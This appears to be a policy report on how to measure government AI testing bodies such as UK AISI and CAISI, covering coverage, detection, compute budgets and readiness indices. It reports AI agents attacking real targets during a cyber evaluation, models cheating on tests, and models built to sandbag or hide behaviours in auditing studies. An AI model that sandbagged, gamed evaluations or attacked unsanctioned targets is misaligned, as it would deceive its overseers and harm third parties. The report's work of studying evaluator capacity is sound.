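| Early access | Days between receiving a model and its release | The developer's schedule |
| New flaws | Serious flaws that the developer had missed | How well the developer tested first |
| Reproduction | Share of the developer's results that the body also gets | How much the developer discloses about its tests |
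| Forecasts | How close dated predictions came to what happened | Events nobody could have foreseen |
| Changes | Fixes, delays or restrictions that followed from a finding | Whether the developer agrees to act |

A body can test only the models it can get, so it helps to split coverage into two parts:

coverage = *T* / *M* = (*A* / *M*) × (*T* / *A*)

*M* is the number of models the body ought to test, *A* is the number it has access to, and *T* is the number it tests. *A*/*M* measures access, and *T*/*A* comes closer to measuring capacity.

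Suppose developers finish 12 frontier models in a year, release eight and use the other four only inside their companies. A testing body gets access to the eight released models and tests six. It has tested 75 percent of the released models but only 50 percent of all 12. The lower figure is more useful to a legislator, because a model can do damage inside a company before anyone releases it. But outsiders seldom know how many internal models exist, so they can usually calculate only the higher figure.

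Coverage falls further if it counts risks as well as models. If the body should check each model for five risks, the 12 models need 60 checks. Testing six models for two risks each completes 12 of those checks, or 20 percent.

Detection measures how good the tests are:

detection = flaws found / flaws present

If the six tested models contain 20 serious flaws and the body finds 12, its detection rate is 60 percent. If the untested models have as many serious flaws on average, the body has found about 30 percent of all serious flaws (50 percent coverage × 60 percent detection).

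Nobody knows how many flaws a real model has, but two teams that test the same model separately can estimate the number. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first team found 60 percent of what the second found, which suggests that its 12 flaws are about 60 percent of the total, or about 20 flaws in all (12 × 10 / 6). The estimate will be too low if both teams use similar methods, because they will tend to miss the same flaws.

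### The published record of UK AISI and CAISI

Beaumont (2025) reports in *Our 2025 year in review* that UK AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but the two totals are not comparable because one model may account for several evaluations.

Both bodies have published results for only some of these models. The table lists evaluations of named models since September 2025, taken from the AI Security Institute's publication list and NIST's website.

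| Published | Tester | Models | Subject of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek models | Performance, security and censorship |
| After 6 November 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | Cyber, software, science and mathematics |
| November 2025 | UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early Opus 4.5 | Alignment (whether models behave as intended) |
| April 2026 | UK AISI | Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber |
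| April or May 2026 | UK AISI | GPT-5.5 | Cyber |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber, software, science, reasoning and mathematics |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber |
| July 2026 | Both | Kimi K3 | Cyber |
| September 2026 | UK AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Unsanctioned attacks in simulations |

CAISI appears in the table only for Chinese models. The American models all come from Anthropic or OpenAI, although The New York Times reported that UK AISI had also found major safety gaps in Google's Gemini. No row covers biological or chemical weapons, though Beaumont lists work on both. UK AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, which is sensible when the research describes how to get weapons instructions out of a chatbot. The public record is therefore probably a poor guide to which risks each body can test.

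The record also gives only a rough idea of how early the testers start. UK AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model in April, but the date doesn't show how long the institute had worked with it. The institute tested a version of Opus 4.5 before release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the model, and four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. Nobody could have recalled the model once its weights were public.

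Evaluators may need to test a model again when a new version appears. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, in three of ten attempts. A newer version succeeded in six of ten and also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version could not. With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck, but an evaluator who tested only the first version would have missed the success on Cooling Tower.

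### Flaws found and changes made

The number of flaws an evaluator reports depends heavily on what it counts as one flaw. Beaumont says that biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed "dozens" of vulnerabilities, and that a test of AI agents with the security company Gray Swan revealed 62,000. The second test was surely not a thousand times as useful. The 62,000 are probably successful attacks, many of which may have exploited the same few weaknesses, while the "dozens" are distinct problems that someone could fix.

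AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. This is good evidence that its testers can find at least one weakness in a leading model, but weaker evidence about what share of the weaknesses they find, because a team that found only one flaw in a hundred in each model would have the same record.

The most useful measure for a legislator would be the changes developers make because of an evaluator's findings, but it is hard to tell which changes those are. The New York Times reports that UK AISI gives its results to the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. The trends report found that one model took experts 40 times as much effort to break as another released six months earlier. The institute's advice may explain some of that improvement, but developers also have their own safety teams.

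Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations when it announced the model, so UK AISI's report six days later can't have caused the restriction, though private findings might have influenced it. Legislators could find out more about the institute's influence if it recorded, for each serious flaw, whether the developer already knew about it, what the developer changed, and whether the attack still worked afterwards.

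### Reproducing results and making forecasts

CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows what an independent evaluator can add. DeepSeek's own results made the model look about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the gap at about eight months.

CAISI first repeated one of DeepSeek's tests, a set of difficult science questions, and got the same result, so it was unlikely to have set up the model badly. It then used other tests, including an unpublished one in which models translate software from one programming language to another. DeepSeek scored 44 percent on that test and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 60, although the two were a point apart on the science questions. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, so it could not have picked them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

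A simple reproduction rate would miss most of this. CAISI reproduced the one result it reports trying to reproduce, a rate of 100 percent, but the important finding came from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. A low rate would also be hard to interpret, because either the developer or the evaluator could have made the mistake.

UK AISI tested the same DeepSeek model and found that its cyber abilities matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The British and American estimates cover different abilities and come from different tests, so the disagreement doesn't show that either team is better.

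Forecasts provide another check on an evaluator's understanding. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. If models could complete one-hour tasks at the start of a year, the first estimate implies 2.8-hour tasks by the end of the year and the second implies 5.9-hour tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later did much better than either trend implied.

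The institute warns that its curve is not a prediction, so it would be unfair to score this as a failed forecast. But the institute tracks the trend to help governments prepare, and a government that had relied on the November estimate would have expected much slower progress than occurred. Evaluators could make their judgement easier to check by publishing forecasts with dates and probabilities. For example, the institute could have stated in April how likely a model was to complete Cooling Tower by July, which one had done by May.

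### How the computing budget changes the result

AI models process text in small pieces called tokens. An agent trying to break into a computer uses tokens to plan, run commands and correct its mistakes, and the evaluator limits how many it can use before the test stops. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 briefing, found that a low limit can make a model look much less capable than it is.

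The institute estimates how long each cyber task would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the strongest models, that length was about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours with the same increase in the limit.

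Some abilities didn't appear with small token budgets. About 8 percent of the institute's narrow cyber tasks took the models at least 10 million tokens to solve, and no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million. An earlier institute paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, reports gains of up to 59 percent when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 100 million.

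Long tasks take more steps, so a fixed token limit cuts them off first. More tokens also let an agent try another approach or start again after a failure. The institute found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a human would take to do the task, at least in hacking and software engineering. Extra tokens help less when the agent can't check its own work. On a test of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget.

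Suppose a regulator gives a model five attempts at each of 100 tasks and pays $5 per million tokens. If every attempt uses its full allowance, the test costs $6,250 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt and $125,000 with a limit of 50 million. A regulator that could afford only the cheaper test might report that the model can do hacking tasks that take an expert two hours, while the same engineers with more money would report 14 hours. If the law required extra safeguards above eight hours, the poorer regulator would wrongly conclude that the model didn't need them.

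The error can also grow over time, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models from the past year, the trend in task length was about 60 percent steeper with the larger budget. If task length doubled every eight months on the small budget, it would double every five months on the large one. A testing body with a flat computing budget could therefore underestimate new models by more each year, even if its staff were improving.

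The 14-hour figure is less certain than the two-hour one. In May 2026, the longest task in the institute's narrow cyber suite was 12 hours long, so 14 hours is an extrapolation unless the institute has since added longer tasks. The institute also said in May that success rates without the small limit were too high for it to calculate a task length.

An evaluator that spends more on testing one model has less left for the next. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the UK institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". It is looking for ways to predict the results of high-budget tests from low-budget ones, and it has released a tool that stops a test once the result is precise enough.

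CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek with American models also set limits of 500,000 or 1 million "weighted" tokens in tests where models acted as agents. The weighting makes these limits hard to compare with the British ones. If higher limits would have helped the newer American models more, the true gap could be wider than eight months.

Tests can also overstate a model's capability if the model gets the answer by exploiting a flaw in the test. UK AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A body that reports no cheating may have better tests, or it may not have checked for it.

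### The incident during UK AISI's tests

In July 2026, UK AISI discovered that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The agents were trying to complete a simulated hacking exercise, and nobody had told them to act against real targets. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 such actions in ten of the evaluation's 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them and an OpenAI model the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

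Judged by output, this is a valuable finding, because the institute had never seen this kind of deception so clearly in the real world. It also exposed weaknesses in the institute's own work. Staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, as was common in such tests. They had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran. A general security alert revealed the problem on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour.

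The institute has since begun adding tighter network controls and live monitoring, and it planned an outside review by METR. These changes resulted from a finding, although the evaluator made them rather than a developer. A legislator who only counted incidents would rank the institute below a body that had the same problem and did not detect it.

The incident also shows how much a negative result depends on the test. Seven months earlier, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Newer models may behave differently, but the institute is also checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour it missed. Even in July, the agents behaved this way in only 8 percent of runs. If the runs were independent, a team that ran the test ten times would have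 had a 43 percent chance of missing the behaviour, but they were not fully independent because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used.

### When a government stops publication

On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out the president's new order on AI. Gizmodo's summary of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, added that CAISI was expected to continue testing models and working with other agencies.

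If CAISI completed 40 evaluations in one year and published five, then completed 50 the next year and published none, an index based on publications would show its output falling to zero even though its work had grown by a quarter. A body could also hide a real decline by publishing old work slowly.

The halt was not complete, since CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, about six weeks after the newspaper's report. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that it failed to produce a full exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the leading American models succeeded in 20 of them. The joint report alone doesn't show whether officials had relaxed the rule,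 made an exception for Chinese models, or allowed publication because Britain was involved. By November, the Associated Press was again reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research.

Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House in June to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that publishing findings would help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. The administration is also reasonably concerned that a detailed report on what a model can attack could help an attacker.

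The new US testing scheme is also largely secret. The president's order calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The White House finished its voluntary framework in August but withheld the text, the testing metrics and the start date, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the scheme's coverage or judge whether its tests are any good.

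CAISI could publish some numbers without revealing anything dangerous, such as how many models it tested, for which risks, how many days before release, and how many serious flaws the developers fixed. It could give congressional committees the details in private. This would give the public a basic record of the center's work and let legislators check whether the numbers are meaningful.

### Who gets access to the models

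Developers give UK AISI access to unreleased models voluntarily, so they can affect its score. A company that expected an embarrassing result could refuse access, provide the model late or share a weaker version. The institute would then have lower coverage and fewer findings, even though its staff were just as good. It could also be tempted to soften its criticism to keep its access, though its publications provide some evidence against this. In September 2026, for example, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

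Governments can also affect the score. During the 17 days in September when UK AISI lost access to new models at the White House's request, both *A* and *T* were zero for those models.

Access to Claude Mythos Preview was also uneven within the US government. The Institute for Progress reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the country's critical infrastructure, still didn't have the model weeks after its release. Amazon and Microsoft were among the companies that could use it for defensive work, according to the Miami Herald. UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing.

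UK AISI may be far more capable than CISA, but comparing their published findings on Mythos provides almost no evidence of that, because CISA had nothing to test. Its coverage was zero because *A* was zero, and the part of the formula closest to capacity (*T*/*A*) can't be calculated. In June, the president's order gave CISA's director a role in developing the classified tests of cyber ability. CISA's work on those tests, if Congress can see it, would be better evidence of its skill than its lack of published findings on Mythos.

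Models with public weights allow a fairer comparison, since any testing body can download them without the developer's permission. UK AISI and CAISI could each test the same model with the same token limit and compare their findings. They would need to work separately, unlike in their joint test of Kimi K3. But this comparison would not show how well either body works with a developer's unreleased models, which may be more capable and have safeguards that public weights lack.

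### Tests with known answers

The detection rate is easiest to measure when someone has planted the flaws. One team trains a model to behave badly in a particular way, and another team tries to find out what is wrong without knowing the answer. If some of the models are harmless, the test can also measure false alarms:

false alarm rate = harmless models flagged / harmless models tested

False alarms matter because most models may not have the flaw being tested for. Suppose five of 50 models hide a dangerous ability. A team that catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 20 percent of the others will flag four dangerous models and nine others, so a regulator that acted on every warning would be wrong about twice as often as it was right.

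UK AISI has given its own researchers a test of this kind. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise about sandbagging, where models hide their abilities during evaluations. One team prepared five models, two of which performed worse than they could unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the team gave them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

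A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify which of the five models were sandbagging. It could read records of the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It caught one of the two sandbagging models but also flagged all three harmless ones, so it classified only one of the five correctly.

The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. This time it found the sandbagging model it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five models correctly, presumably because it still suspected all three harmless ones. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full abilities, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, which made the two kinds hard to tell apart.

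These results don't show that UK AISI's staff are poor evaluators. The team that planted the flaws was deliberately trying to defeat its colleagues, and a developer might never try so hard to deceive a regulator. The same methods worked better in an easier practice round. Other bodies may lack a similarly poor score only because they never tested themselves this way. The results are also partly about access, because the most promising methods require more of it than outside evaluators often get, according to AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*.

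The exercise was also far too small to give a reliable detection rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. With one success on two sandbagging models, the true rate could be almost anywhere from 1 to 99 percent. Estimating it to within about ten percentage points would require roughly 100 flawed models, and estimating the false alarm rate with similar precision would require another 100 harmless ones. Testing all 200 at the British team's 48 person-hours per model would take 9,600 person-hours, or a year's work for six people.

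AI agents can run such tests on a larger scale. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit to it. An AI investigator then questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools, making up to ten guesses each time about the hidden behaviour.

The investigator included the right answer among its guesses in 35.5 percent of runs when it had only ordinary chat, and in 58 percent with its best tool, which used another AI model to generate many varied prompts. Some tools that examined the model's internal workings lowered the rate, in one case to 22.3 percent, which suggests that more access doesn't help an evaluator who can't use it well.

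How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered more than the tools. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. For models that had learned it from example conversations, the published averages imply a success rate of about 31 percent. A testing body could therefore look excellent or poor depending on who chose the models. The rates are also generous, because a regulator can't accuse a developer of ten different things and count one correct guess as a success. Since every model had a planted behaviour, the test couldn't measure false alarms.

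AuditBench measures an AI investigator, so its scores are weak evidence of the ability of staff at UK AISI or CAISI. Its models are also public, so evaluators could learn the answers in advance. To test a government body fairly, someone outside it would need to prepare new models with hidden flaws, include harmless ones and set a realistic time limit. The flaws might be too easy to find if the body's own staff planted them, or too hard if developers did. Testing bodies in different countries could prepare models for one another and give each team the same computing budget.

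## What government AI readiness indices measure

AI readiness indices mostly measure things other than how well a country can oversee AI developers. A legislator who wants to know that may well start with them anyway, because they already compare almost every government in the world, while tests with planted flaws could compare only a handful of testing bodies.

### How to build an index

A composite index turns many measurements into one score. Its makers choose indicators, such as the number of data centres or whether the government has an AI strategy. Because these come in different units, the makers rescale each one to a common range, weight it, and add up the results.

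For its AI Preparedness Index, the IMF rescales each indicator *x* with a simple formula:

*y* = (*x* − *x*min) / (*x*max − *x*min)

The country with the lowest value gets 0 and the one with the highest gets 1. The total score is then:

score = *w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + ... , where the weights *w* add up to 1

This kind of rescaling makes each country's score depend on the other countries' figures. If three countries have 10, 20 and 50 AI researchers per million people, they score 0, 0.25 and 1. If the top country's figure then rises to 90, the middle country's score falls to 0.125, even though it still has 20 researchers per million.

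The weights matter even more. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), a paper on Stanford's ranking of national AI activity, notes that weighting and aggregation attract substantial criticism. The invented example below scores two countries out of 100 on the strength of their AI industry and on their oversight of it.

| | AI industry | Oversight | Total with 75% on industry | Total with equal weights |
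|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 30 | 75 | 60 |
| Country B | 50 | 80 | 57.5 | 65 |

Country A leads if industry has more than about 56 percent of the weight, and otherwise Country B does. Adding the scores lets a strong industry make up for weak regulators, so someone who sees only that A scored 75 cannot tell that its oversight is poor.

### The Oxford Insights index

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, probably the best-known ranking. The latest edition, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), ranks 195 governments on 69 indicators, grouped into 14 dimensions and six pillars. The weights in the table are estimates, but they reproduce the published totals of eight countries to within 0.01 points. The last column shows how much each pillar adds to or subtracts from the American lead over Britain.

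| Pillar | What it covers | Weight | US | UK | Effect on US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | AI strategy, resources for it, international cooperation | 10% | 92.50 | 100.00 | −0.75 |
| AI infrastructure | Computing power, technical infrastructure, data | 25% | 91.77 | 72.49 | +4.82 |
| Governance | Principles, protection of rights, regulatory compliance | 15% | 82.50 | 92.27 | −1.47 |
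| Public sector adoption | Government's own use of AI and digital services | 15% | 92.87 | 68.93 | +3.59 |
| Development and diffusion | AI industry, skills, use across the economy | 25% | 88.16 | 68.46 | +4.92 |
| Resilience | Social, economic and environmental effects, security risks | 10% | 78.28 | 83.30 | −0.50 |
| Total | | 100% | 88.36 | 77.75 | +10.61 |

The United States comes first, followed by France, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, South Korea, Germany, Singapore and China. Less than one point separates the Netherlands in fourth place from China in eighth, so small changes in method can move a country several places.

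The 2024 edition weighted its three pillars equally, according to UCLA's *Data Critique*, a student project. If the new edition had weighted its six pillars equally, Denmark would have risen from 11th to fifth and China would have fallen from eighth to 12th. China scores much higher than Denmark on infrastructure and industry but much lower on the government's own use of AI.

Errors can also change countries' ranks. Oxford Insights first published this edition in December 2025 with some incorrect scores, then replaced it in January. The December version ranked China sixth and the Philippines 49th (Cruz, 2025, *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*), while the corrected version ranks them eighth and 43rd. Asia Business Daily linked growing concern about South Korea's competitiveness to its fall from third place to eighth, but the corrected version ranks it fifth.

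The index also depends on what outsiders can see. Iida and colleagues say China's position probably understates its abilities, because its government is not very open about its AI projects and data on how it uses AI are hard to get. The same difficulty would affect any score for a testing body that publishes little, such as CAISI.

### How much of the score concerns oversight

The Oxford report defines its six pillars but does not list all 69 indicators, so those that bear on oversight are easiest to count by pillar. Only the definitions of governance and resilience mention regulatory compliance or monitoring new risks. None of the six definitions mentions people who can test a model, access to developers' systems or the power to demand changes.

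Even if every indicator in those two pillars measured oversight of developers, oversight would make up only a quarter of the score. A country with zero on both pillars and full marks on the rest would score 75 and rank tenth.

In practice the share is surely much smaller than a quarter. The resilience pillar covers AI's effects on jobs and the environment as well as risks to national security. Kenya ranks 18th on it, ahead of Canada and the Netherlands. Kenya may well deserve that rank, but it is very little evidence that anyone in the Kenyan government could find a dangerous capability in a new model.

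Governance scores can be high even where there is no regulator yet. In the January edition, 19 of the 27 EU member states scored 80 or more for governance. According to Króliński, only nine member states had officially designated their authorities under the AI Act in early 2026, so at least ten governments scored 80 or more before doing so. Germany scored 91 two months before its government sent the enforcement bill to parliament.

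Iida and colleagues partly attribute Western Europe's strength in policy capacity, governance and resilience to the EU's AI legislation. France and Germany can get credit for this law even though the EU AI Office, rather than either country, enforces its most relevant part. The office belongs to none of the 195 governments scored, so its staff and budget have no score of their own.

### The IMF, UNESCO and OECD

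The IMF's AI Preparedness Index covers 174 economies. It is a simple average of four dimensions: digital infrastructure, human capital, technological innovation and legal frameworks. Only legal frameworks could include oversight, so oversight could contribute at most a quarter of the score. According to NDTV, Singapore scored 0.80, Denmark 0.78 and the United States 0.77, while China came 31st with 0.63.

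Two indices may agree because they miss the same things. Levy Yeyati (2025) compared seven AI indices in *Are we ready for AI?* and found a correlation of 0.93 between the IMF's scores and those of an earlier Oxford edition, where 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together. A country's high score on one therefore adds little information to a high score on the other. The average correlation across all seven indices was only 0.33, partly because they cover different countries and years, but also because they define readiness differently.

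The readiness assessment developed by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, is a national exercise in which officials and outside groups examine a country's laws, economy, education, science and technical capacity. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a diagnosis that leads to recommendations, including on institutional capacity, rather than a fixed scoring scheme. The assessment could therefore reveal a shortage of testers in a particular ministry, but it isn't meant to rank countries and wouldn't give legislators a score to compare with another country's.

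The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published the technical paper for its own index in February 2026. The index measures how far members have carried out the organisation's recommendation on AI, using 28 indicators in five areas: research and development, the wider conditions for AI, governance and policy, skills and jobs, and international cooperation (OECD, 2026). Only the governance area is likely to provide much information about regulators, and even there a country could score well by adopting policies it lacks the staff to enforce.

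### First place and a small testing body

The United States had the highest Oxford score but one of the smaller oversight budgets. Its CAISI had an appropriation of $10 million in fiscal 2026 and cannot compel developers. Britain, which ranks third, planned to spend several times as much on UK AISI.

The United States leads Britain by 10.6 points overall. The infrastructure and AI industry pillars contribute 9.7 points to that lead, and the government's own use of AI contributes another 3.6. Britain scores higher on the other three pillars, including the two closest to oversight, which narrows the gap.

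The overall rank makes American oversight look better than it is, but a legislator who used the governance score alone would underestimate the government's technical ability. That score puts the United States 27th, behind Viet Nam, Ukraine and the Philippines. Yet CAISI had completed more than 40 model evaluations by May 2026, and few of the 26 governments ranked higher are likely to have a body that could do the same.

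The United States also ranks high on other indices. Levy Yeyati compared seven and found that the US's best and worst ranks were four places apart, while China's were 31 apart and India's 61. So the mismatch between the US rank and the US oversight body is not unique to the Oxford Insights index.

### Why a strong industry raises the score

Most of what these indices count helps a government or a company adopt AI, such as fast networks, skilled workers and good public data. These resources help a regulator only indirectly, for example by giving it more engineers to recruit, and the regulator then has to outbid companies that want to hire them.

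A large AI industry also gives the regulator more to do. If several frontier developers moved to Canada and raised its score for development and diffusion by 20 points, its total would rise by five points, enough to lift it from 12th place to third. Its oversight bodies would have more models to examine with the same staff, so the capacity gap would widen even as the country's ranking improved. A measure of oversight would have to treat the industry as part of the regulator's workload.

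The size of that workload also depends on where companies develop models. Oxford Insights' chief executive expects a clearer division between "model makers", the few countries able to build the most advanced AI, and "model takers", which have to manage its effects. A model taker can rely largely on other countries' tests, but the United States is less able to do so. An index that applies the same weights to both kinds of country can't reflect this difference.

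Indicators that record whether something exists are easy to satisfy. Egypt and Serbia got the maximum score of 100 for policy capacity, the same as Britain and Australia, while Switzerland got 39. Swiss officials are unlikely to be so much worse at making policy, so the scores seem to depend heavily on published strategies and similar commitments.

Levy Yeyati warns that countries "invest for the index" by publishing glossy strategies or setting up showcase institutions. On an indicator that records only whether a country has an AI safety institute, a new institute with five staff would count the same as UK AISI with 250.

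### What the makers say they measure

Makers of government AI readiness indices mostly don't claim to measure oversight. Oxford Insights used to ask how ready a government was to use AI in public services. In the new edition, it asks how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public". The reasons Iida and colleagues give include that the public can gain from AI in schools, hospitals and businesses as well as in government offices, and that the company believes a broader question better matches how governments want to use the index. The company also tries not to favour one policy approach, so one country can meet its goals through voluntary programmes and another through legislation.

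This is a fair defence against the complaint that the index neglects testing bodies. The pillar scores can help a minister decide whether to invest in data centres or train civil servants. But the new question weakens the defence a little, because Iida and colleagues now count reducing AI's harms among a government's roles. Governments can hardly reduce those harms if they have to rely on developers' claims about what their models can do.

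The OECD says in the questions and answers for its *AI Index* that the index is not meant to rank countries and does not measure overall AI readiness. The IMF acknowledges that preparedness is hard to measure because nobody is sure which institutions an economy will need for AI to be widely used. Xavier (2026) concludes in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that such indicators are necessary but do not fully represent the quality of governance.

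People tend to leave out these cautions when they repeat the results. Headlines have room for a country's rank but seldom for an explanation of what it measures. A politician who says that a country "leads the world in AI readiness" may give voters the impression that its government has the technology under control.

### Newer comparisons of AI regulation

Some indices focus on rights and rules, and different countries lead them. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) rates the policies and practices of 80 countries. Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Britain ranked highest, and the United States was not among the leaders. The Global Index on Responsible AI, which now covers 135 countries and jurisdictions, looks at evidence that governments have carried out their policies and at the role of civil society. In Levy Yeyati's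 comparison, an earlier edition had a correlation of −0.44 with Stanford's measure of AI activity, so countries with more AI research and industry tended to score somewhat lower on responsible AI.

The framework that Prabhakar and colleagues published in August 2026 addresses oversight more directly. It scores a country's official AI documents, including laws, strategies, guidance, institutional mandates and budgets. The evaluator first fixes a cutoff date and lists every document, which prevents anyone from adding a favourable one later. The evaluator scores each item from 1 (a proper search finds no relevant provision) to 5 (a provision is fully specified) and must cite the text that supports each score. If the evidence is too thin to tell whether a provision exists, the evaluator marks the item "not scorable" and leaves it out of the average.

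The items belong to 25 criteria in five categories: risk and safety, feasibility, scope, people's rights, and social and economic benefits. The institutional capacity criterion assesses whether the responsible body has a clear mandate, independence, staff, expertise and stable funding. This is much closer to the capacity gap than anything in the Oxford pillars' definitions. Another criterion covers independent audits and red teaming.

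However, institutional capacity has little influence on the total. Each category has a fifth of the weight, and this criterion is one of six in its category, so it counts for 3.3 percent of the total. Moving from the lowest possible score on it to the highest would raise a country's total by only 0.13 points on the five-point scale. Prabhakar and colleagues advise readers to start with the category results and the evidence behind them, partly because a country with a high total can still be weak in one area.

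The framework has not yet been used to rank countries, but one item, the legal force of AI-specific rules, illustrates how it would score them. The EU and South Korea would get 5 because they have binding AI laws. Singapore would get 2 because its main AI framework is voluntary, however detailed it is. In the Oxford index, Singapore is only two places and half a point behind South Korea.

The United States would probably not rank first under this framework, at least on safety and rights. It has no comprehensive federal AI law, and Stanford HAI describes a federal shift towards deregulation while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills. The framework leaves out state law unless the evaluator declares a wider scope, so by default the United States would get no credit for California's SB 53. That law requires frontier developers to monitor risks and be more open about them, with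 fines of up to $1 million. The United States might still do well on innovation, so its overall rank is hard to predict.

Scores based on documents can be misleading, and Britain is an example. Its principles for AI regulators have no statutory force, so it would presumably score about as low as Singapore on that item. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underrate an institution that works well without detailed published rules, and UK AISI seems to fit that description. The method can also overrate a carefully written law that nobody enforces. For example, the AI Act's requirement that national authorities have adequate resources would have counted in the EU's favour even while most member states were still choosing those authorities.

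Two evaluators could also disagree about whether a provision is clear or only partial. Prabhakar and colleagues want evaluators to score separately and publish how closely their scores matched before they discussed them. They also warn against reading much into small gaps between countries until someone has tested the results with other weights. That would be good practice for the older indices too, given how easily Denmark and China change places.

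## Whether staff and money predict good oversight

Staff counts and budgets are useful to a legislator only if regulators with more staff and money tend to do better work. To check this, researchers need an industry where they can observe both the resources and the results. Banking is probably the best choice, because thousands of banks do similar business, supervisors record the hours they spend on each one, and bank failures are easy to see.

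### Separating cause from effect

A simple comparison of staffing and failures can easily mislead, because regulators send staff where they expect trouble and governments hire more people after a disaster. For example, the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by about half after the financial crisis of 2007–09.

The same problem arises when comparing firms. Suppose 10 percent of risky firms and 2 percent of safe ones would fail with ordinary inspection. A regulator triples its inspections of the risky firms, which cuts their failure rate to 6 percent. The more heavily inspected firms still fail three times as often as the others, so the extra inspections look harmful even though they prevented four failures per hundred firms.

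To get around this, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, looked for differences in supervision unrelated to a bank's own risk, using records of the hours Federal Reserve staff spent on each bank. For example, each of the Federal Reserve's 12 districts has its own supervisors, so a bank gets fewer hours when other banks in its district need more attention. The largest banks in a district get 86 percent more hours than banks of similar size and rating elsewhere. Small, healthy banks need an examination only every two years, so their hours rise and fall on a predictable schedule.

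Eisenbach and colleagues estimated that doubling the hours supervisors spend on a bank cuts its chance of severe stress in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3 percent. For the riskiest banks, the estimated reduction was about 8 points. When they did not try to separate cause from effect, the estimate was close to zero.

The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. "Severe stress" includes getting one of the two worst ratings, and supervisors are the ones who assign those ratings. The estimated reduction in outright failure was about one percentage point, but only 0.5 percent of banks fail in an average year. Taken literally, the estimate implies that doubling the hours would push the average bank's chance of failure below zero.

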